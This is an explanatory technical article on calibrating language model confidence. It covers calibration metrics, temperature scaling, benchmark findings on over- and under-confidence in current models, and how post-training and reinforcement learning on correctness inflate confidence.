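# Calibrating language model confidence: detecting over- and under-confidence and correcting it with an auxiliary model

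## Confidence, accuracy and how the gap between them is measured

A language model can give each answer a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the answer is to be right. Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the answers are right, so that about 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are correct. Models are often overconfident or underconfident. The simplest correction rescales the probabilities that the model already computes. A more ambitious one trains a second model, called an auxiliary calibration model, on graded answers from the first, called the target model. A person or a program grades these answers by marking them right or wrong against ground truth. Both corrections are developed on one set of questions and applied to another, and the main practical doubt is whether they still work on the new set.

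Users cannot judge how far to trust an answer from a model's accuracy alone. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out that two models that are both right 90% of the time are not interchangeable if only one is less confident on the 10% it gets wrong, because that model's users know which answers to check. Developers seldom publish measures of calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no measure of calibration.

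### Where a confidence comes from

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer $y$ to a question $x$ gives the probability of the whole answer:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Token-probability confidence is the product of the probabilities a model assigns to each token in its answer. It is easiest to interpret on a multiple-choice question, where the answer is a single letter. On longer answers the product shrinks with length, so ten tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.35. A common correction is to take the $L$-th root, where $L$ is the number of tokens, which gives 0.9 in this example. A model also spreads its probability over every way of phrasing the same fact, so a low figure for one phrasing may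 reflect the number of alternatives rather than doubt about the fact.

A second way to measure a model's confidence is to prompt it to write a number, such as "90%", after its answer. This method needs no access to the model's internals and works on almost any task, but the stated confidence changes with the wording of the prompt.

Agreement among repeated samples can also measure confidence without access to the model's internals. The user asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how often the answers agree. If seven of ten samples give the same answer, that answer's confidence is 0.7. For free text, the user also needs a way to test whether answers mean the same thing. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) describes methods that compare every pair of sampled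 answers, record the similarities in a matrix and use it to calculate each answer's confidence from how closely it connects to the rest. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei et al., 2024) classifies such methods separately from token-level and self-verbalised ones. Measuring agreement requires several generations per question, and it gives a wrong answer full confidence if the model repeats it in every sample.

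These numbers can differ for the same answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model's token probabilities may be well calibrated while its stated confidence is badly calibrated, or the reverse, so a finding about calibration means little unless the reader knows which kind of confidence the researchers measured.

### Calibration, overconfidence and underconfidence

The standard definition in machine learning comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Write $C$ for the confidence and let $A$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Calibration is perfect when

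$$\Pr(A = 1 \mid C = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

A model is overconfident at $p$ if its accuracy on answers given with confidence $p$ is lower than $p$, and underconfident if it is higher. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. The curve lies on the diagonal where the model is calibrated, below it where the model is overconfident, and above it where the model is underconfident.

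The probability in the definition is taken over a population of questions and answers, so a single answer cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated. For example, a correct answer given with 0.6 confidence is no evidence of a fault. Calibration also depends on the population as well as the model. The same model can be calibrated on trivia but overconfident on law because its accuracy at a given confidence is lower on the legal questions.

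### Expected calibration error

Since any test has finitely many answers, researchers sort them into bins of similar confidence and compare confidence with accuracy inside each bin. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in the bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\,\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $N$ the total, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and mean confidence. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at two levels of confidence:

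| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | +0.20 |
| 0.55 | 40 | 28 | 0.70 | −0.15 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.18. The mean confidence over all 100 answers is 0.79 and the accuracy is 0.73, a difference of only 0.06. This difference is smaller than the ECE because overconfidence at 0.95 and underconfidence at 0.55 partly cancel in the overall averages, while the ECE uses absolute values. The difference is still useful because its sign shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident on average. The benchmark *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports it next to the ECE as the calibration gap, with positive values for overconfidence and negative values for underconfidence.

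The ECE depends on the choice of bins. With ten bins of equal width, the two groups in the table fall into separate bins and the ECE is 0.18. With only two bins, divided at 0.5, both groups fall into the upper bin and their errors partly cancel, which lowers the ECE to 0.06 for the same answers. Narrow bins have the opposite problem and can show error where there is none. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives every answer a slightly different confidence close to 0.8, and each answer gets its own bin. Each right answer then has a gap of about 0.2 and each wrong answer a gap of about 0.8, so the ECE is about 0.32 even though the true calibration error is zero.

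ECE is also inflated in less extreme cases. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated classifier a million times, with 200 predictions per run and the customary 15 equal-width bins, and the ECE was routinely well above zero. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) gives the theory for a squared version of the measure. Binning can only understate the true error when data is unlimited, but with limited data the estimate is biased unless there are few bins relative to the number of answers. One proposal is to let the number of bins grow with the cube root of the sample size.

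Roelofs and colleagues recommend bins that hold equal numbers of answers, which proved less biased than bins of equal width. Their own method, the sweep, uses the largest number of such bins for which accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. They also used each measure to choose the best of three recalibration methods for each of ten image classifiers. They chose correctly for three classifiers with the ordinary ECE and for seven with the sweep. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses the sweep for language models.

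Stated confidences are also hard to bin because they cluster on round numbers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100 and found that each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. Most bins are then nearly empty, and a few values determine the ECE. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) partly addresses this by using a separate bin for a confidence of exactly 1. Comparing ECE figures across papers is therefore risky, and small differences are meaningful only when the papers use the same bins and number of answers.

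### Scores that reward truthful probabilities

Two older measures need no bins. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $a_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - a_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. In the example above, a right answer with 0.95 confidence scores 0.0025 and a wrong one scores 0.9025. The average over all 100 answers is 0.23.

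Brier (1950) proposed the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* to stop forecasters at the US Weather Bureau from "playing the system", or issuing whatever forecast would score well instead of the one they believed. Brier's version adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, including both rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2. For a yes-or-no event, it gives twice the modern figure. In Brier's example, it rained on three of ten days, and the ten forecasts scored 0.19. A forecaster with no skill who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

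Negative log likelihood (NLL) puts a logarithm in place of the square:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[a_i \ln c_i + (1-a_i)\ln(1-c_i)\bigr]$$

Under negative log-likelihood (NLL), an answer given with confidence $c$ has a loss of $-\ln c$ if it is right and $-\ln(1-c)$ if it is wrong. When a model spreads its probability over several options, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct option. NLL penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. In the example, the NLL is 0.74, and the 15 wrong answers at 0.95 account for about three fifths of it. A wrong answer at a confidence of exactly 1 has a loss of 1 under the Brier score but an infinite loss under NLL, so anyone who applies NLL to stated confidences must first lower any that are 100% slightly.

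Both measures are strictly proper scoring rules. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define such a rule as one under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, and by no other report. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If an answer has a chance $q$ of being right and the report is $p$, the expected cost is

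$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the reported confidence $p$, and the squared term is zero only when $p = q$, so the expected loss is lowest there. With $q = 0.7$, reporting 0.7 gives an average loss of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for an underconfident 0.5 and 0.30 for an overconfident 1.0. Setting the derivative of the expected NLL to zero also gives $p = q$.

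Absolute loss, the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, shows why this property matters. At $q = 0.7$, a truthful report of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.42, while a report of 1.0 has an expected loss of only 0.30. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a teaching note, states in an exercise that the best report under absolute loss is always 0 or 1, so a model trained on this loss would learn to exaggerate.

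### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.73 and is right 73% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but its confidence does not help in deciding which answers to check. It lacks discrimination, which is usually measured by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. The constant model scores 0.5. The model in the worked example scores only 0.53, because its accuracy at 0.95 confidence is only slightly higher than at 0.55.

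AUROC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the confidences. If a model gave 0.6 to every right answer and 0.5 to every wrong one, its AUROC would be 1, but at 73% accuracy its ECE would be 0.43. A correction that rescales the confidences without changing their order can therefore fix calibration completely while leaving AUROC unchanged. To raise AUROC, a correction needs further information about the question or the answer.

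Proper scoring rules respond to both calibration and discrimination. In the worked example, replacing 0.95 with 0.75 and 0.55 with 0.70 would remove all the calibration error and lower the Brier score from 0.230 to 0.197. Rescaling could fix little else in the original confidences. To three decimals, the corrected score is the same as that of the constant model, which has no discrimination at all.

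Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, conclude from this double nature that systems should be compared by proper scores, not ECE. The invented figures above support this. The model with 0.6 confidence on right answers and 0.5 on wrong ones has a very poor ECE, but its Brier score of 0.18 is better than the perfectly calibrated constant's 0.20, and it is plainly more useful. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense instead want a calibration score reported with every benchmark result. They consider AUROC less useful in deployment because it does not show whether answers given 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. The two positions are closer when the aim is to correct a model. Ferrer and Ramos accept calibration measures for diagnosis during development, and prefer to measure the drop in a proper score after recalibration, which is 0.033 in the worked example.

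### Temperature scaling

The best-known correction uses a single number. Before a model turns its output into probabilities, it has a raw score $z_k$, or logit, for each option $k$. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by the same positive number $T$, the temperature:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At temperature $T = 1$ the model's probabilities are unchanged. A higher temperature moves them towards equal probability for every option, and a lower one moves them towards certainty. With two options, the probability of the higher-scoring option is $1/(1 + e^{-d/T})$, where $d$ is the difference between the scores. For $d = 3$ this is 0.95 at temperature 1, 0.82 at temperature 2 and 0.73 at temperature 3.

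Temperature scaling divides every score by the same positive number, which cannot change which option scores highest, so accuracy stays the same. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that it is the only linear adjustment of the scores with this guarantee. The paper also shows that the formula works equally well with the logarithms of the probabilities in place of the raw scores. The same method can adjust a stated confidence, with "right" and "wrong" as the two options.

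To find the temperature, a developer takes a set of labelled questions that the model did not train on, keeps the model fixed, and looks for the $T$ with the lowest NLL on the correct answers. Accuracy cannot guide the search because changing $T$ does not change it. Suppose the score difference is 3 on every question, so that the model always gives its leading option a probability of 0.95, but only 80% of those options are correct. The best temperature lowers 0.95 to 0.80, which requires $T$ = 3/ln 4, or about 2.2. In real sets, the score difference varies from question to question, so the best $T$ is a compromise among them.

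The search is easy because, as Mattei and Loureiro show, the loss is a convex function of $1/T$ and has a single minimum if the set contains at least one error. If it contains none, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, and the procedure drives every confidence to 1. A small calibration set may contain no errors by chance, and the correction would then produce the overconfidence it was meant to remove. One safeguard they mention is to forbid temperatures below 1.

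Guo and colleagues popularized temperature scaling with results on image and text classifiers. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%, and fitting one temperature reduced it to 1.3%. Matrix scaling, a more flexible method that fits a whole matrix of weights, raised it to 25.5% because so many weights overfit a small labelled set. Mattei and Loureiro trace the use of temperature for calibration to a test that the statistician David Cox proposed in 1958, though Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use. Users of language models know temperature mainly as a setting for how varied the generated text should be. That setting uses the same formula, but a person chooses its value by taste rather than fitting it to labelled answers.

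A single temperature can correct overconfidence or underconfidence, but not both at once. In the worked example, the 0.95 answers need a lower confidence and the 0.55 answers a higher one. The temperature with the lowest NLL, about 2.6, lowers 0.95 to 0.76, which is nearly right, but it also lowers 0.55 to 0.52, which is further off than before. The ECE falls from 0.18 to about 0.08, and almost all of the remaining error is underconfidence that the correction has made worse.

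Guo and colleagues also assume that the labelled questions and the later ones come from the same distribution. A temperature fitted on trivia is not guaranteed to calibrate the model on legal questions, where the relation between score and accuracy may differ. Refitting it requires labelled legal questions, and Shen, Das and colleagues (2024) observe in *Thermometer* that users who apply a language model to a new task often have no labelled data for it.

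## How well current models' stated confidence matches their accuracy: ConfidenceBench

ConfidenceBench is a set of 200 multiple-choice questions for testing stated confidence. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and ranks them by Brier score.

The questions have four options each and fall into four categories of 50. Spatial questions describe a physical scene. In one example, a marble is in a mug with a hole in its base, someone turns the mug over onto a table, and the question is where the marble is. Mathematics questions need several steps of precise calculation. Word-lookup questions ask for a word in a well-known text, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel. "Unknowable" questions concern details that only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a Madrid kiosk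 on a certain day. ffrench-Constant wrote all 200 by hand, and the team keeps them private to keep them out of training data.

After each question, the prompt asks for a letter and a whole-number confidence from 0 to 100, where 100 means certain, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among the four options. Each model answered every question three times. If a response had no usable answer, the researchers substituted a random letter at 25% confidence, because dropping these responses would have made models that refuse the hardest questions look better. Most refusals were on word lookup questions, where OpenAI's models and the older Gemini models often declined to quote copyrighted books. GPT-5 Nano gave no usable answer to 18.7% of the questions.

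### Scores and the guessing baseline

The benchmark's baseline is the score of someone who guesses at random and honestly reports 25%. This person is right a quarter of the time, with a squared error of 0.75², and wrong the rest of the time, with a squared error of 0.25²:

$$0.25 \times 0.75^2 + 0.75 \times 0.25^2 = 0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.1875$$

The last column of the table gives $q(1-q)$ for each model's own accuracy $q$, which is the score the model would get by always stating $q$ as its confidence.

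| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | Brier score if confidence always equalled accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.096 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.124 | 0.220 |
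| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.169 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 | 0.247 |

Five of the 15 models scored worse than the guessing baseline of 0.1875, but that baseline is hard for models of middling accuracy to beat. A model that is right half the time and always states 50% is perfectly calibrated, yet it scores 0.25. The last column is a fairer comparison. Claude Opus 4.1 scored worse than the guessing baseline, but its varying confidences still did better than a constant 67% would have. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have done just as well by stating 69% after every answer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have done far better with a constant, because nearly all its confidences were either close to 25% or above 80%, and its accuracy hardly rose with them.

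ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. On Brier score alone this is a thin result, because Claude Opus 4.6 leads only beyond the third decimal and both scores vary by more than that between runs. However, Opus 4.6 reached the same score with lower accuracy, so its confidences must have contributed more. They improved on a constant confidence by 0.079, compared with 0.040 for the Gemini model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro make the point more clearly, with almost equal accuracy and Brier scores of 0.145 and 0.213.

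Within each generation, the larger Claude and Gemini models scored better than the smaller ones, and Claude Opus improved from 0.191 to 0.149 to 0.103 over three releases. But newer and larger models did not always score better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than both of the older Gemini 2.5 models, and GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting (0.141) did worse than the smaller GPT-5 Mini and Nano (0.131 and 0.133), though differences that small could be due to chance.

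Models were underconfident on the unknowable questions. They tended to state 25% confidence but were right much more often, so the answers were evidently guessable to some degree. The human tester got 28% of them right, about what chance would give, but was a single volunteer with internet access and one minute per question, so the human results do not represent people in general. The four categories were also chosen to provoke particular kinds of error, so a model's score is a poor guide to its calibration on a user's own questions. Outsiders cannot check the answer key because the questions are private.

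### Small open models and unreadable confidences

ConfidenceBench used one wording of the prompt. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested how much the wording matters for small open-weight models. Their confidence results cover five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.2 3B, Phi-4-mini, Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each model answered 500 questions from each of five benchmarks under five versions of the prompt. The researchers then sent a follow-up message asking for its confidence as a decimal between 0 and 1.

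On MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam-style benchmark with ten options per question, the models were right 16% to 29% of the time. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. Gemma 3 4B had the widest gap, with about 94% confidence and 16% accuracy. Token-probability confidence on the same answers was 25 to 60 points lower than stated confidence, which made it much closer to the models' actual accuracy. On the four easier benchmarks, neither measure was consistently better calibrated.

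The gap between stated confidence and accuracy depends partly on how researchers ask for the confidence. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal changed the gap by less than 10 points for four models but reduced it from 60 to 32 points for Llama. The 32-point figure comes from a single version of the prompt, the only one that gave enough readable replies.

The researchers' program could not always extract a confidence number from a model's reply. Under one version of the prompt, it extracted a number from 42% of Mistral's replies on MMLU-Pro, 21% on a science benchmark and under 5% on three text-classification benchmarks. On film-review sentiment, it found one in only 1 of 500 replies. Under three other versions, it usually extracted a number from at least 80% of Mistral's replies, the minimum the researchers required to include a result in their averages. Phi-4-mini fell below that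 level once, at 76%. The follow-up allowed replies of only eight tokens, so a model that began with a sentence could run out of tokens before giving the number. These models are far smaller than the ones in ConfidenceBench, and the gap of 60 to 78 points comes from one hard benchmark.

### Overconfidence on hard questions, underconfidence on easy ones

Question difficulty explains much of the variation in calibration. The preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* tested 11 models on six sets of questions and found that their average confidence was 88%, while their accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, where they averaged 58.6% accuracy. All but the smallest were underconfident on science trivia and school reading comprehension, which were easy for the models.

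Such sets differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built LifeEval, in which little besides difficulty changes. A model receives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the true probability for any guess. Models were overconfident for the 1-year range, with average confidence of 34.2% against a true probability of 9.6%, and underconfident for the 20-year range, with 80.5% against 92.0%.

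This pattern arises whenever confidence changes less than accuracy does. A model that always states 80% confidence is overconfident on question sets where it scores below 80% and underconfident where it scores above. Claude Haiku 3 came close to this on LifeEval: its confidence barely changed with difficulty, so its overconfidence rose almost one for one. The average slope of overconfidence against difficulty was 0.73 for ordinary chat models and 0.17 for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. However, LifeEval contains only one type of question, and the life tables may have been in the models' training data.

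The hard-easy pattern also means that the choice of questions largely determines how overconfident a model looks. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) consists of 2,500 expert questions, and when it first appeared, models with under 10% accuracy had calibration errors above 80%, measured with a root-mean-square version of ECE. By August 2025 the most accurate model on the leaderboard, at 25.3%, had an error of 50%. University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) lists GPT-5 with that accuracy. Part of the early error came from question selection. The organisers accepted only questions that several leading models had failed, which removed the models' right answers and kept their confident mistakes.

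### Asking for confidence before the answer

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tried to reduce overconfidence on hard questions by asking for confidence and answers separately. In their method, Answer-Free Confidence Estimation, the model reads ten questions and estimates how many it could answer correctly, without answering any. A separate prompt then collects the answers. The researchers compared this with five other methods on physics, chemistry and biology questions at high-school, college and expert level. One of the five asks for a confidence along with each answer, and another is a quiz-like prompt in which the model answers ten questions and estimates its score in the same reply. The table gives the ECE for those two and the new method, in percentage points, averaged over the nine combinations of subject and level.

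| Model | Confidence with each answer | Quiz-like prompt | Answer-Free Confidence Estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 27.0 | 24.7 | 14.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.2 | 38.7 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 17.9 | 13.2 |

These averages come from the paper's subject-by-subject results because its summary column swaps the averages for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The last two columns are the best test of the idea because both use one estimate for ten questions and differ only in whether the model also answers the questions when it gives the estimate.

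Nearly all the benefit was on hard material. On expert chemistry, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 48.5 when it was asked for its confidence after each answer to 16.1 with the new method. On college biology, where all three models were right about 90% of the time, ECE rose from 1.4 to 17.1 for Llama and from 4.2 to 17.1 for Claude. Xu and colleagues report that models, like people, are underconfident on easy tasks, but the method itself produced most of the underconfidence in these two cases, since errors of 1.4 and 4.2 leave little room for it under the ordinary prompt. The method also overcorrected on 100 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark, where GPT-4o went from averaging 87% confidence and 31% accuracy with the ordinary prompt to 25% confidence and 36% accuracy. The method also gives only one estimate for ten questions, which does not help a user decide which of the ten answers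 to check.

A related experiment suggests why the answer's presence matters. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open-weight models a question with a proposed answer, placed in either the model's own turn of the conversation or the user's. When asked for their confidence as a percentage, the models rated the same answer 18 points higher on average when it was in their own turn. Moving answers to the user's turn improved calibration, but the test favoured any change that lowered confidence, because the researchers tested every question with each of its four options as the proposed answer, so three quarters of the proposed answers were wrong.

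### Smaller tests on newer models

Evidence on the newer models that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have since released comes from smaller studies. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, and later dropped one whose answer was disputed. Stated confidence did well. DeepSeek had an ECE of 0.029 and an AUROC of 0.956, and Sonnet had an ECE of 0.048 and an AUROC of 0.937. But DeepSeek made only nine errors and Sonnet eight, so a single error can move the AUROC by more than 0.1.

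Automatic matching against the answer key had marked seven right answers wrong, and each would have counted as overconfidence. The researchers rechecked only answers marked wrong, so any wrong answers marked right remain uncorrected. They also reworded the confidence question without changing its meaning. Confidence in the same answers moved by 4 to 8 points on average, and 4% to 9% of answers crossed an 80% threshold. A product that hides answers below 80% confidence would therefore show or hide some of them depending only on the prompt's wording.

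Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, found both large underconfidence and large overconfidence on a single task. Six models had to match three short exam answers about happiness with the writers' ages and sexes. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with an average confidence of 67%, while DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time with an average confidence of 88%. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy (63%) and confidence (64%) nearly matched. Lee chose the texts because the teenager's was the most formal, and showed the same three to every model repeatedly. The percentages therefore describe performance on one misleading puzzle, and Lee presents the work as a case study.

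Forecasts on much harder problems were far too high. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, with a probability for each. After the researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly formulated, 87 remained. The model's average forecast was 61.7%, but it solved nine, or 10.3%, with proofs checked in the formal language Lean. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time. The model made these forecasts before attempting the problems, so asking early did not prevent overconfidence here.

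The model's stated confidence was more useful for ranking the problems than as a probability of success. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher and 5 of the other 70, and the AUROC was 0.714. The AUROC is uncertain because there were only nine successes, several of them on closely linked problems. The selection of problems also made overconfidence more likely, because the model kept only conjectures it rated at 50% or more, which favours those whose difficulty it had underestimated.

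## How training separates confidence from accuracy

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. Pre-training teaches it to predict the next token in a very large body of text and produces a base model. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, typically with example conversations and then with reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of responses that receive a high reward. Base models tend to have well-calibrated token probabilities, but post-training tends to make the calibration worse.

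### What text prediction rewards

Pre-training minimises negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is a strictly proper scoring rule. If 70% of the texts that begin with a given passage continue with the same token, the model minimises its expected loss by giving that token a probability of 0.7.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) contains the best-known evidence that post-training worsens calibration. On part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, OpenAI compared the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to the letters A, B, C and D with how often each letter was right. The base model was "highly calibrated", and post-training made its calibration significantly worse. A loss of knowledge is an unlikely explanation, because the two versions were about equally accurate on average across the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI tried. OpenAI did not test the steps of post-training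 separately, so it is unclear which of them worsened calibration, and the result covers only single-letter answers.

### When a base model is calibrated over meanings

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extended the question to free-text answers. They sampled 50 responses to each question, counted answers such as "Paris" and "It's Paris" as the same, and graded the most common answer. They measured confidence as the share of responses that gave that answer. Base models were well calibrated by this measure without being trained for it, and the paper offers a theory of why.

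Suppose the leading meaning gets 70% of the probability on some set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Making every phrasing of that meaning less likely, until together they have 60%, and sharing the remainder among the other answers in proportion would change the average loss by

$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.7}{0.6} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.3}{0.4} \approx -0.023$$

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that an adjustment of this kind can lower a model's loss exactly when the model is not perfectly calibrated over meanings. They then assume that pre-training finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn, though they have only partly proved this.

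The adjustment is easier for some questions than for others. To make "Paris" answers less likely, the model must change its probabilities from the first token onwards, and the right change depends on how likely the finished answer was to mean Paris. The model must therefore be able to estimate the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, though it need not identify the right one. It can plausibly do this for a capital city, but on a hard mathematics problem the final answer depends on working that it has not yet written. Step-by-step reasoning, or chain of thought, improves accuracy because the answer depends on this working, and it should break calibration for the same reason.

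More than 650 experiments, on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, largely agreed with the theory. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated on both trivia and mathematics, and small models were calibrated about as well as large ones. Base models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step about mathematics. On school problems, their most common final answer was almost always right, even though it often made up only a weak plurality of the samples.

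Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed cause. They trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, to predict a model's own distribution of final answers from the question. The worse the adapter predicted this distribution, the worse the model was calibrated. This test could be used to predict miscalibration on tasks without graded answers. However, the evidence is a correlation across five sizes of one model and three answer styles, all on school mathematics.

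The theory predicts calibration only while training minimises NLL. Consistent with this, the base Mistral 7B model and a version trained on example conversations, which still minimises NLL, were better calibrated than a version further trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) to favour one response over another. The theory covers agreement among samples, not stated confidence. It also requires questions similar to the training text, and Nakkiran and colleagues would expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common human misconceptions.

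### Reinforcement learning on correctness alone

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) tracked a model's confidence during training. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), sampling eight responses to each problem and making those that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely.

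Over about 120 training steps, the model's average token-probability confidence on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, a standard deviation of about 0.03, so by the end nearly every answer had almost the same high confidence.

The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks. Positive calibration error, or PCE, counts only bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. Accuracy differs between the two kinds of confidence because stated confidence needs a different prompt.

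| Confidence measured | Stage | Accuracy | ECE | PCE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Before | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Token probability | After | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated | Before | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated | After | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

The run improved calibration as measured by ECE because accuracy rose by 11 points, closer to the model's already high confidence. But where token probabilities were overconfident, they became more so. Stated confidence did not become more overconfident, but its AUROC fell almost to chance, so it barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

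The directions of these changes are more trustworthy than their sizes. ECE cannot be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. On the 2024 competition, the trained model was right 42.5% of the time, so an average confidence of 0.98 implies an ECE of at least 0.55, but the paper reports 0.370. The average confidence and the ECE must have been computed from different measures of confidence. PCE also exceeds ECE in the table, which the paper's formula does not allow. Ma and colleagues probably averaged PCE over only the overconfident answers.

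The reward accounts for the rise in confidence. Take a question with two possible answers, where the better one has a chance $q$ of being right and the model gives it with probability $p$. The expected reward is

$$qp + (1-q)(1-p)$$

With $q = 0.7$, the expression is 0.58 at $p = 0.7$ and 0.70 at $p = 1$, so training pushes $p$ towards 1. The expression equals one minus the expected absolute loss, so maximising it exaggerates confidence just as minimising absolute loss does.

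Ma and colleagues make a stronger claim, that without a term favouring varied output the optimal model puts all its probability on a single response. Their appendix does not prove this, because any distribution over correct responses earns the full reward. The reward therefore allows a collapse onto one response but does not require it. Near-certainty is justified on training problems that the model always gets right, but it becomes overconfidence on new problems, where the model remains nearly certain although it is less accurate. The run also had no penalty for moving away from the starting model, and such a penalty might have slowed the change.

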